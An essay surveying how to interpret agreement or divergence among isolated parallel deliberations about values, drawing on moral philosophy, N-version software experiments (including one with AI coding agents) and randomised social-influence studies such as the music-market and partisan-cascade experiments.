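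Carlsmith objects that asking the idealised self whether its own idealisation was sound is too easy a test. If someone brainwashed you into wanting nothing but paperclips, they could probably also make you believe the brainwashing had enlightened you. A captured run would presumably approve of its own deliberation in the same way, so its approval is very weak evidence that it wasn't captured.

Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising the amount of helium, and he expects none of the remotely plausible ones to favour torturing cats. They could agree about a lot while differing over how to weigh the things they care about. Where they differ, he thinks choosing which of them to listen to is partly an act of creation, and no further fact about him would settle it.

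This complicates the definition of drift as change that comes from chance and not from reasons the starting people would accept. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, ignoring an intuition and revising the principle are both legitimate responses to a conflict, and the starting people could accept either. Which one happens is a matter of chance, so after many conflicts the conclusion may depend more on chance than on anything else. It seems best to call this path dependence and to keep "drift" for changes that the starting people would reject if someone explained how they came about. People outside the deliberations would see much the same scatter from path dependence as from drift.

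### What a split among the runs establishes

Suppose the question has a single right answer, as moral realists believe. Realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. Two incompatible answers can't both be right, so when runs disagree, some of them must be wrong. If ten runs split five, three and two between three incompatible answers, at least five are wrong, but if all ten give the same answer, they could all be right or all be wrong.

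A split doesn't show which runs went wrong, or why. The smallest group may be the only one that found an important piece of evidence. For example, if nine other runs never looked into whether fish suffer, the community that learned they do would be the outlier, even though its run was honest. Anyone who treated outliers as drift would discard the best answer. The other nine runs would be mistaken, but not because of drift, since they stayed where they started.

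If there is no single right answer, and values depend in some way on the people who hold them, runs seeded with different people may reach different conclusions that are each right for the people concerned. This can't explain divergence between copies of one person, because they began with the same values. If they diverge, either some drifted or the person's starting values did not settle the question. In the second case, the divergence may be harmless.

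Divergence caused by the order of topics would still be worth knowing about, because whoever sets the order could choose the conclusion without lying to anyone or interfering once the run has started. Even someone who would be content with any of the answers therefore has a reason to ask who set the seeds.

### From agreement to moral truth

The philosophical case for trusting convergence comes largely from history. In 1994 Michael Smith claimed that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that it has already settled disagreements that once looked as stubborn as today's. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on unobvious moral truths that reason can discover. In 2016 Michael Huemer pointed out that over the last few centuries, opinion in almost every country has become more liberal on slavery, torture, colonialism, women's suffrage and much else. He thought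 this happened because liberalism is correct and people have slowly overcome the biases that kept them from seeing this. He added that if a lack of convergence would be evidence against moral truth, then convergence must be evidence for it.

Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that moral opinion has converged, but denies that this is evidence of moral truth. People also come to agree for what he calls arational reasons, which don't come from rational debate about what is true. Some speakers persuade by rhetoric or good looks. In an experiment from the 1930s, people watched a spot of light in a dark room and at first reported very different movements, but their reports grew more alike once they had to describe them to a group. People may also want agreement for its own sake, as when a football team needs everyone in the same colour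 but doesn't much mind which. Rulers can also make dissent expensive, as in early Islamic states, where non-Muslims paid a special tax. This gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, which later generations absorbed as their own.

Realists reply that these are local accidents, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them all to push in the same direction for centuries. Hassan answers that a single arational process could produce a broad trend. For example, norms that suit human emotions may survive better, or equality may spread because most people feel safer under it. To infer truth from convergence, a realist would have to show that moral argument caused the convergence, and that people changed their minds because the arguments were good.

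Parallel runs would test Huemer's claim better than history does. Human history is closer to a single run, because societies have traded with, preached to and conquered one another throughout. If the civilisations in a hundred isolated runs all abolished slavery, the explanation could not be that one empire had imposed its views on the rest.

Isolation also changes which of Hassan's causes matter. Gifted orators would still win arguments inside each run, but if their talent is unrelated to their opinions, they will push different runs in different directions. Such accidents make runs diverge, and an arational cause can make them converge only if it pushes every run the same way.

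Isolated runs could converge for reasons unrelated to moral truth. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) attributes the spread of liberalism to two processes. Many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and as societies grow richer and better at suppressing violence, their members find it easier to empathise with others, which also encourages liberalism. Cofnas argues that neither process tracks moral truth, since empathy is a product of evolution, and that convergence on liberalism therefore supports neither side. Both processes could operate in every run with prosperous human inhabitants, even if the runs were isolated from one another.

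Runs may also converge on means but not ends. A society that cares most about making paperclips and one that cares most about making staples would probably both forbid theft, because a society that permits theft makes less of everything. Runs that agree about theft, promises and violence might still reach very different conclusions about what the universe should be like.

Hassan limits his argument to ordinary people and says it doesn't obviously apply to moral philosophers, though he is sceptical about them too. A run of careful scholars would be somewhere in between, presumably with less rhetoric and coercion than history but the same human psychology.

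### When knowledge is the best explanation

People give weight to agreement among physicists even though physicists can be vain or timid. Bernard Williams, a philosopher who doubted that ethics resembles science, thought the two differ in what explains agreement. In science, the best explanation may be that the answer represents how things are. Williams thought people might well come to agree about ethics too, but that their agreement could not be explained this way. J. L. Mackie, another sceptic, attributed scientific disagreement to inadequate evidence, but found this implausible as an explanation of deep moral disagreement. Hassan adds that biologists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about what sort of experiment would settle it, whereas moral philosophers have thought experiments and analogies but no consensus on how much these prove.

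Aviezer Tucker and Boaz Miller both argue that a consensus is a sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Tucker says the group should be large, free from coercion, and so varied that its members have nothing else in common that could explain their agreement. Miller also asks for social diversity, along with lines of evidence that seem to support each other and a shared understanding of terms and standards of evidence. He includes the last condition because people who use the same words in different senses only appear to agree.

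Parallel runs would easily meet some of these conditions. There could be thousands of them, and no run could coerce another, though members of a run could still coerce each other. But making the runs more diverse tends to leave them with fewer common standards. Randomised copies of one person share their terms but lack diversity, while Wei Dai's simulated civilisations are diverse but lack shared terms.

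Both kinds of run, if their inhabitants are human, also share human psychology. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, gave this as the main reason to expect people to agree after long reflection. Humans are drawn to symmetry and simplicity in moral arguments. If three people find a pie, all three are bound to think of giving each person a third.

If human psychology would have led every run to the same answer whether or not it was true, a realist can't treat the agreement as evidence that it is true. The realist would want runs by minds unlike ours, or at least some reason to think human psychology is a good guide to moral facts.

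Yudkowsky's own view gives shared psychology a different role. He holds that morality has no source outside humanity, and that "right" refers to something like a huge calculation that human minds partly embody. On this view, human psychology is part of what makes an answer right, so it can't be a distortion to remove. The runs can still be wrong, because the calculation stays fixed even if people change. For example, a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right. Agreement among the runs is then evidence of what the calculation gives, provided that the participants' values haven't all been altered in the same way.

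A commenter on the essay explained why a change in people's moral feelings would be hard to detect. Suppose someone rewrote large parts of everybody's brain overnight. If the change led people to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, their bridges would fall down and they would soon notice. If it changed their moral feelings, no such failure would alert them, and their intuitions would still seem right when they consulted them.

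A common starting culture is easier to control for than a common psychology, because the people outside the runs can vary it. They could seed some runs with people from monasteries, some with people from trading cities and some with nomads. If the runs agree only when they start from the same culture, the agreement probably comes from that culture. If they agree whatever culture they start from, a realist still has to rule out human psychology as the explanation. Someone with Yudkowsky's view already has most of the evidence they could hope to get.

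Carlsmith worries that some idea might take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take, and still be in some sense wrong. The runs would then agree completely. A realist can at least say that they are all mistaken, but someone who defines value by the endpoint of reflection has no obvious way to say so. Carlsmith suggests that nobody has to obey their idealised self. If you learned that long reflection would turn you into a villain, you could treat this as one more fact about yourself and decline to follow.

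### Patterns over time

If the people outside can see how the spread between runs changes as the runs go on, and not just the final answers, they may be able to say more about its cause. Each of the three causes in the table is likely to produce a particular pattern, but it can also occur without that pattern, and each pattern can have another cause.

| Cause | Expected pattern | The cause without the pattern | The pattern without the cause |
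|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The spread between runs widens with time | People in every run share a bias and drift the same way | Honest thinkers settle the same conflicts differently, as in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model |
| Honest convergence | The spread narrows, from different starts and by different arguments | The question has several acceptable answers, so honest runs stay apart | Self-interest and empathy push every run the same way, as Cofnas suggests |
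| Capture | A conclusion becomes fixed abruptly | A ruler's pressure works over generations, as in Hassan's example of the tax | A discovery settles the question within weeks |

Drift should keep widening the spread between runs if it moves each one randomly and nothing pulls them back. Suppose each run's view can be placed on a scale, such as the weight it gives to fairness compared with happiness, and that every century the view moves by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If all the runs start at the same place, the standard deviation between them after t centuries is √t points, which is one point after a century and ten points after 10,000 years.

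If a pull also moves every run a tenth of the way towards some common position each century, before the random movement, the spread settles at 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3 points, instead of growing without limit. Copies of one person start with no spread and reach about 2.1 points after ten centuries. Over the same period, a varied set of civilisations goes from a spread of 5 points to about 2.8. The same process makes the copies appear to drift and the civilisations appear to converge.

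Whether the deliberations seem to diverge or converge depends heavily on the seeds. Slightly randomised copies start so close together that they have almost no room to converge, so nearly any movement will look like drift. Very different civilisations have plenty of room, and nearly any common pull will look like convergence. The arithmetic is the same whether the common position is the truth or a prejudice that humans tend to fall back into.

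This is why honest convergence also requires the runs to reach their verdict by different arguments. Suppose that three runs decide to protect animals, one out of religious duty, one to reduce suffering and one because its members wouldn't accept cruelty if they might have been born as animals. The different arguments rule out a single clever phrase as the cause of all three decisions, but a shared feeling could still be the cause. People often reach a verdict by feeling and look for an argument afterwards, so three groups that pity animals might well invent three different justifications. It would help to know whether the runs changed their verdicts when they found their arguments or had held the same verdicts all along.

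Capture is the easiest pattern to confuse with success. If somebody proves that a popular moral theory contradicts itself, everyone may abandon it within a month, which from outside would look like the work of a demagogue. One sign of capture is that the conclusion no longer responds to new evidence. After an honest discovery, people can usually say what would change their minds again, whereas someone who has captured a deliberation has reason to prevent anyone from asking.

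Another test Carlsmith discusses is whether the persuasion would have worked for any content. With emulated people, this could in principle be an experiment. The people outside would start a fresh run from just before the change of opinion and have the same speaker argue for the opposite conclusion. If the speaker persuades the audience again, the cause is probably the speaker rather than the argument. The test can fail in both directions. It would flag people's attachment to whatever home town they happen to have, though few would call that brainwashing. And some ideas may take hold of people because of their content, in which case the opposite idea would not persuade them and the test would wrongly clear the original.

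### What shorter runs add

Short runs are useful as a reference because the people who started them can still understand them. Longer runs are supposed to be better because they have had more time to think, but Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop. If ten copies thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years sound better, and a larger number is always available. He would be inclined to listen to a patient version of himself who travels through space and time and reports back, but his confidence begins to weaken as he imagines it building civilisations and enlarging its mind until he can no longer follow what it says.

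They also help with the randomised-copies suggestion of comparing runs of different lengths, by showing whether late disagreements are large. One commenter compared extrapolation to finding the lowest point in a landscape. From a distance there is one broad valley, and anyone walking downhill will head towards it. Close up, the valley floor has many separate hollows, and walkers who set off in the same direction may end up in different ones. Runs that agree after a century but disagree after ten thousand years may be like these walkers. If their late conclusions all lie in the valley that the short runs were heading towards, they disagree only over details, and an AI could act on what they share. If some have left the valley, drift or capture becomes much more plausible.

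Measuring only the spread of answers can miss the most important change. Suppose that ten runs last one year, ten last a century and ten last 10,000 years. The one-year runs all favour answer A, the century-long runs split six to four between A and B, and the longest runs all favour B. The first and last groups look equally sound because each is unanimous, but something has moved the runs from A to B. The cause could be a discovery, a bias that works slowly or an argument that nobody can resist.

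The century-long runs are the ones to examine, because they include both answers at the same age. If all four runs that favour B have encountered an argument that the other six have not, the people outside can present it to new one-year runs. If these stay with A, the argument was probably not enough by itself, and some slower change may have made the older runs receptive to it. If they switch to B within a week, the argument is persuasive enough to explain the change, whether or not it is a good one.

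## Independently written software that failed on the same inputs

People comparing deliberations would rarely know which answers were right. Software engineers have tried a similar check on computer programs, where they can count the mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams, without talking to each other, each write a program from the same specification, which states what the program must do. A computer then runs all N versions on each input and uses the output that most of them give.

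When a system runs only two versions of a program, a disagreement between them works as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe two early cases in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the slats and flaps disconnected if its two programs kept giving different outputs. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement turned the signals red.

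Using several versions of a program was attractive because, if three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates therefore thought that cheap, lightly tested versions would be good enough, and one suggestion was to buy them from hobbyists by mail order. But nobody had designed an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently.

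### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson published their experiment in 1986. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check fifteen conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could use any reference books. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

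Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when programs failing independently at the same rates would have done so on about 127. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one university doesn't explain the joint failures.

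Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it is 180 degrees when that point is in the middle. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another program to fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake.

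Programs could also fail together without sharing a mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different errors that made programs fail on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Finding no common error in two programs therefore does not show that they will fail on different inputs.

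Majority voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed on about one in a million if the failures had been independent.

### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

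Avizienis blamed a casual programming process and the use of student programmers. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by one of the critics, though they acknowledged that the critic's inputs might have been unusually hard. The critics had used student programmers too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the faults of a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

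Critics also complained that 200 tests were too few. But the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests were only a final screen. Knight and Leveson also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. This may be because people who write tests overlook the same awkward cases as people who write programs.

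The critics also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for the programs to differ. Their own specification was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson pointed out that much of the extra length was instructions on which algorithms to use, which would make the programs more alike.

The critics' most substantial claim was that their own experiment had produced a different result, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs. But they had counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures, and they never tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did test this, on twenty programs from four universities, using a method close to the critics' own. It also found that the programs did not fail independently.

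One criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment matters more for deliberations than it did for aircraft. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. One critic objected that such a system gives a wrong result only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no majority output has also failed to do its job, which is surely right for a plane in the air. But if several deliberations go wrong in different directions, their disagreement gives the people outside the warning they want. The figure of 1,255 may therefore overstate how often a comparison would have missed the problem.

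### Some inputs are harder than others

A year before the experiment was published in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why independently written programs should be expected to fail on the same inputs. They considered everyone who might have written the program, and the proportion of them, f(x), whose programs would fail on input x.

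1. Take one input x and pick two programmers at random. They work separately, so both of their programs fail on x with probability f(x)².
2. For an input picked at random, the probability that both fail is the average of f(x)² over all inputs.
3. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (mean of f)² + variance of f.

The first term is what you would get by assuming independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So two programs written in isolation fail independently on any particular input, but not on an input picked at random, because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard.

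Suppose f, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.01 for 90% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 10%. The mean is 0.059, so independence predicts that two programs will fail together with probability 0.059², or about 0.0035. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 0.025, which is about seven times as high. Once one program fails, the chance that the second fails on the same input rises from 6% to 43%. The correlation is about 0.39, which limits the effective number of runs to fewer than three, no matter how many programs you write.

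Voting does little to reduce errors on the hard inputs. If the output is a simple yes or no, a majority of three programs is wrong 5.0% of the time and a single program 5.9%, and nearly all of the improvement is on the easy inputs. If f on the hard inputs is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the error rate is 6.9% for a single program, 6.5% for three and 7.1% for seven. With very many programs it approaches 10%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong on every hard input.

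### Making the versions differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to work by different methods. If method A has difficulty function f and method B has difficulty function g, then

P(both fail) = (mean of f) × (mean of g) + covariance of f and g.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose each method finds 10% of inputs hard, with the same numbers as before, but the hard inputs are different for the two methods. The chance that two programs, one from each method, both fail is then about 0.001, less than a third of the chance if failures were independent and less than a twentieth of the chance for two programs written by the same method.

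This is encouraging, but it depends on knowing where each method is weak. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that engineers seldom know this. They add that a very different method may be a worse one, and that two programs, one written by a good method and one by a bad method, can fail together more often than two written by the good method. When three programs vote, using different methods can make the group less reliable even if all the methods are equally reliable on average.

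Superficial differences between programs seem to help little. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 89,402 programs that people around the world had submitted to a programming website to solve 60 problems. Pairing programs written in different languages brought only a small extra benefit. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), van der Meulen's thesis, shows how errors clustered on one of these problems. On their first attempt, 8,069 people got it wrong, and their programs failed on 1,012 different sets of inputs, but only a few of these sets occurred often.

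More surprisingly, the thesis also reports that bad programs failed almost independently, and that the more reliable the programs were, the more their faults coincided. Comparing two reliable programs still cut undetected failures by a factor of about a hundred on average. Reliable programs probably share more of their faults because careless slips differ from person to person and are easy to catch, so the faults that remain come mostly from difficulties that everyone has. If deliberations behave the same way, choosing more careful people would reduce mistakes but make a larger share of the remaining ones common to every run.

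*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used the original specification, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the screening tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs out of a million, against a prediction of 115. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is very large, although a much smaller one would contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

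Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times, although the worst single program had failed 10,469 times. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

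### From programs to deliberations

Eckhardt and Lee's model also applies to isolated deliberations if f(x) is the proportion of all possible runs that get question x wrong. For example, people find it hard to feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, so if the runs have human inhabitants, f might be high on questions that depend on very large numbers. Most runs might then agree on a wrong answer even though no one had manipulated them.

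Littlewood and Miller's result suggests varying how the runs work as well as who is in them. Some runs could start from particular cases and others from general principles, in the hope that the two groups err on different questions. Nobody knows whether they would, because nobody has measured f for a moral question.

Nobody could measure it the way Knight and Leveson did, either. They had a specification and a reference program, so they could tell which outputs were wrong. They also tested the programs on a million inputs, whereas a deliberation might answer only a few questions that matter. Because a finished program doesn't change, these experiments are evidence about shared mistakes but not about values that drift over thousands of years.

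Some earlier experiments on N-version programming were closer to comparing deliberations. In two of them, the researchers assumed an output was correct if both programs gave it, so they could not have noticed when both programs made the same mistake.

Asking the people in each run which questions they found hardest, and trusting agreement on those questions less, would partly substitute for a reference program. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers a similar question, and the answers were surprisingly alike. But this would work only for difficulties that people notice, and a programmer who forgets that an angle can be 180 degrees probably doesn't find the problem hard.

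## Randomised experiments with parallel groups of people

When people deliberate together, a chance remark on the first day can affect what everyone believes by the end. Social scientists have studied this by running the same social process several times with separate groups and randomly assigning people to them. The groups then differ at the start only by chance. If their conclusions differ by more than those chance differences can explain, the cause must be something that happened inside the groups.

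### Eight music charts

The best-known experiment of this kind is about pop songs. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 14,341 people 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors to their website, mostly from another site popular with teenagers, could listen to a song, rate it and download it. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed.

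The researchers did this twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. The second time, the songs appeared in a single list with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

A song's market share is its downloads divided by all the downloads in its world. Salganik and colleagues used it to define two measures:

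- Inequality is the average difference in market share between two songs in the same world, scaled to run from 0 (all songs equally popular) to 1. This is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes.
- Unpredictability is the difference in one song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs.

Some of the variation between worlds would be due to chance, especially since the average song in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per world. To measure how much, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the visitors who had seen no download counts into two halves, compared the halves as they had compared the worlds, and repeated this a thousand times.

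Downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts, and songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between the random halves of that group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. If a song's popularity among people who chose independently measures its quality, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with 2,930 people from a different pool.

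Carlsmith expected a similar pattern among his idealised selves, who would all reject torturing cats but might disagree about much else. If deliberations resemble the music worlds, parallel runs will agree about the extremes, but their conclusions about the cases in between will depend on how each run unfolded.

The songs' popularity seems to have affected what people listened to more than how they judged it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) modelled the same data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The equivalent in a deliberation would be a community that judges each argument fairly but rarely hears the unpopular ones.

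There is some dispute about how long the differences between worlds would have lasted. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split the downloads in each world into earlier and later halves and compared each half with the ranking by independent listeners. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78. A random sample of independent listeners would have reached 0.79, so the effect of influence on the ranking had almost disappeared. In the second experiment, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent listeners. The correlation fell in one of the sixteen worlds.

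He explains that nobody can try 48 songs, so many early visitors, who had no download counts to guide them, missed the best songs and could download only mediocre ones. Later visitors mostly tried the popular songs, which tended to be good, so they downloaded better ones. He disputes that the order of the songs stayed unpredictable, but accepts that their market shares did. The same song could come first in two worlds but be slightly more popular than the next song in one and vastly more popular in the other. Likewise, two deliberations might both rank happiness above fairness but give them very different weights, and an AI that had to trade one against the other would need the weights.

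### Parties that swapped sides

Political opinions were less stable than musical taste. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments with ten worlds each. Participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies or using robot lawyers. In eight worlds, each person saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with the statement. In the other two, people answered without this information. The researchers did not plant any opinions, so whoever happened to answer first in a world set its starting point.

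In the first experiment, information about the parties more than doubled the gap in agreement between them. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap was 29 percentage points with the information and about 10 without it. Among the rest, it was 21 points with it and 8 without. In the two worlds without the information, the parties didn't differ significantly on any issue.

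The parties often swapped sides between the other eight worlds, though someone who saw only one of those worlds might have put the gaps between the parties down to deep differences in values. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the reverse was true. Macy and colleagues counted such reversals on 13 of the 20 issues, presumably leaving out gaps too small to distinguish from chance. When they compared the worlds two at a time and counted every gap, the party more likely to agree changed in 49% of comparisons, about as often as a coin toss would predict.

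A simple model shows how people can agree strongly within a world while different worlds reach opposite majorities. Suppose nobody starts with an opinion, so the first person in each world answers yes or no at random. Everyone after that sees which answer is ahead and gives the same answer with probability 0.9. In a large world, about 90% of people will end up on one side, but which side is random, so two worlds have the same majority only half the time. The correlation between two people in the same world is 0.64. By the formula for the effective number of runs, a world of any size carries no more information than about 1.6 independent people (1/0.64).

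This can't be detected from a single world, because its members agree and can probably explain why. Comparing worlds reveals it quickly. If each world's outcome is a coin toss, two worlds will agree by chance half the time, five will all agree about 6% of the time, and eight less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that parallel runs can catch arbitrary conclusions, at least when chance events in one run are independent of those in another.

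The first few people to answer had a lot of influence. The gap between the parties among the first ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without information about the parties predicted the outcome much less well, with a correlation of 0.18. If a deliberation worked like this, someone who wanted to capture it would do best to join early, and Wei Dai would be right to worry about who joins the first group.

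These worlds didn't correct themselves over time as the music worlds had. Macy and colleagues attribute this to showing people only which party was ahead, which meant a few dissenters made no visible difference unless they reversed the lead. In the music experiments, every download of an unpopular song raised its count and so encouraged the next person to try it. A deliberation whose members hear that "most of us reject this view" might get stuck in the same way as the political worlds, even if the majority is only 55%.

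The second experiment produced less arbitrary results. Before giving their own opinions, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100 for correct predictions. Macy and colleagues had expected this to strengthen the influence of earlier participants, but it weakened it. The worlds without party information now predicted the outcomes better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The researchers' best guess was that having to explain a position drew people's attention to the statement itself. If so, asking members of a deliberation for reasons before telling them how others have voted might make the runs diverge less, though the experiment changed several things at once.

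### False popularity

In these experiments, options gained an early lead by chance. Other researchers have deliberately given an option an early lead, which is closer to what someone trying to capture a deliberation would do.

In 2008, Salganik and Watts inverted the music website's chart in two worlds after visitors had been downloading songs for a while. They swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second most and second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. At first, people downloaded bad songs more than their quality warranted. Salganik and Watts emphasised that, for most songs, the false popularity became partly real, although the very best songs recovered in the long run.

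van de Rijt draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the reversal had favoured the worse song, and in every one of these the worse song's lead shrank after the reversal. Even the best song, which had fallen to the bottom of a long list, overtook the worst among later visitors, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before anyone could see whether all the songs would have returned to their proper places.

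An option keeps a planted lead only if its share of newcomers' choices is at least as large as its existing share. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but 95% of the early choices are for A. If newcomers go halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's choices, 55% of them choose A. If the next group is shown the average of 95% and 55%, which is 75%, only 45% choose A. The share keeps falling towards 15%, because each new group's share is halfway between 15% and the share it is shown.

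To check this over a longer period, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people seven questions with two answers each. Some were about taste, such as wallpaper and modern art, others were about election candidates or environmental policies, and one was a visual puzzle with a correct answer. On each question, between 31% and 41% of people chose the less popular answer when they couldn't see other people's choices. He then showed a much larger group a false count that gave this answer about 93% of the vote, and updated it as real people chose. The first hundred people chose this answer about half the time, and the next hundred somewhat less. By the end, the other answer had a majority on all seven questions.

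In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, which van de Rijt also reanalyses, people had to say which of three lines matched another line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. So someone trying to capture a deliberation may have to silence every dissenter, which is much harder than winning a majority.

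The false lead survived on two of the seven questions when van de Rijt also restricted what people could choose. Each person saw only the answers of two randomly chosen predecessors, and had no choice if those answers were the same. A popular answer then stayed popular because many people could not choose the alternative. Someone who controls what a community can read is therefore probably more dangerous than someone who only lies about what most of its members think.

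False praise may also last longer than false criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 website comments, in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave some comments a fake positive vote and others a fake negative one. The fake positive votes attracted more positive votes. The fake negative votes attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out.

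These results are reassuring about capture by a planted opinion, but less so about correctness. In van de Rijt's experiments, the "superior" answer is the one that most people choose on their own, so the groups were returning to what their members already preferred. If most members had started with a prejudice, the separate groups would presumably have converged on it, even if the correct answer had been planted.

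### Groups that replaced their members

Over thousands of years, a deliberation might replace all its original members, or its members might change so much that they are effectively different people. In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell studied the effect of replacing members on a small scale in a laboratory. They began with a group mostly of actors, who publicly exaggerated the size of a visual illusion, and the few real participants went along with them. They then replaced the actors one at a time with new participants, and later replaced those participants with others. Baum, Richerson and colleagues report in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* that the exaggeration persisted for several replacements after the last actor left, before the estimates gradually returned to normal.

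For those few "generations", the group held a false belief that somebody had planted, although nobody present wanted to deceive anyone. A search for a captor would have found nobody. The belief faded because each newcomer could look at the illusion and make their own estimate. It is less clear what would correct a planted moral belief, since newcomers might learn their moral intuitions from the people who already held it.

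Baum and colleagues ran a version in which one choice was better. Groups of four students chose between red and blue cards, each with a scrambled word to solve. A red card paid everyone 10 cents. A blue card paid everyone 25 cents, but the group then had to wait for one, two or three minutes. Since a word took about a minute to solve, red earned each person about 10 cents a minute. Blue earned about 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute wait, 8.3 with a two-minute wait and 6.3 with a three-minute wait. Every 12 minutes, a new member replaced the longest-serving one, for 10 to 15 generations.

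Six groups faced each waiting time. With the three-minute wait, all six strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute wait, they generally preferred red, but two groups later shifted a long way towards blue. With the one-minute wait, when blue was better, the groups preferred blue only weakly overall, and their choices varied a lot.

The groups therefore converged reliably on the better choice when the worse one cost them more than a third of their earnings, but not when it cost a fifth or less. They could also discuss the problem and see their earnings. A community that reaches the wrong answer in ethics may never get such feedback, so even if the mistake is large, its runs might differ as much as the groups with the one-minute wait did.

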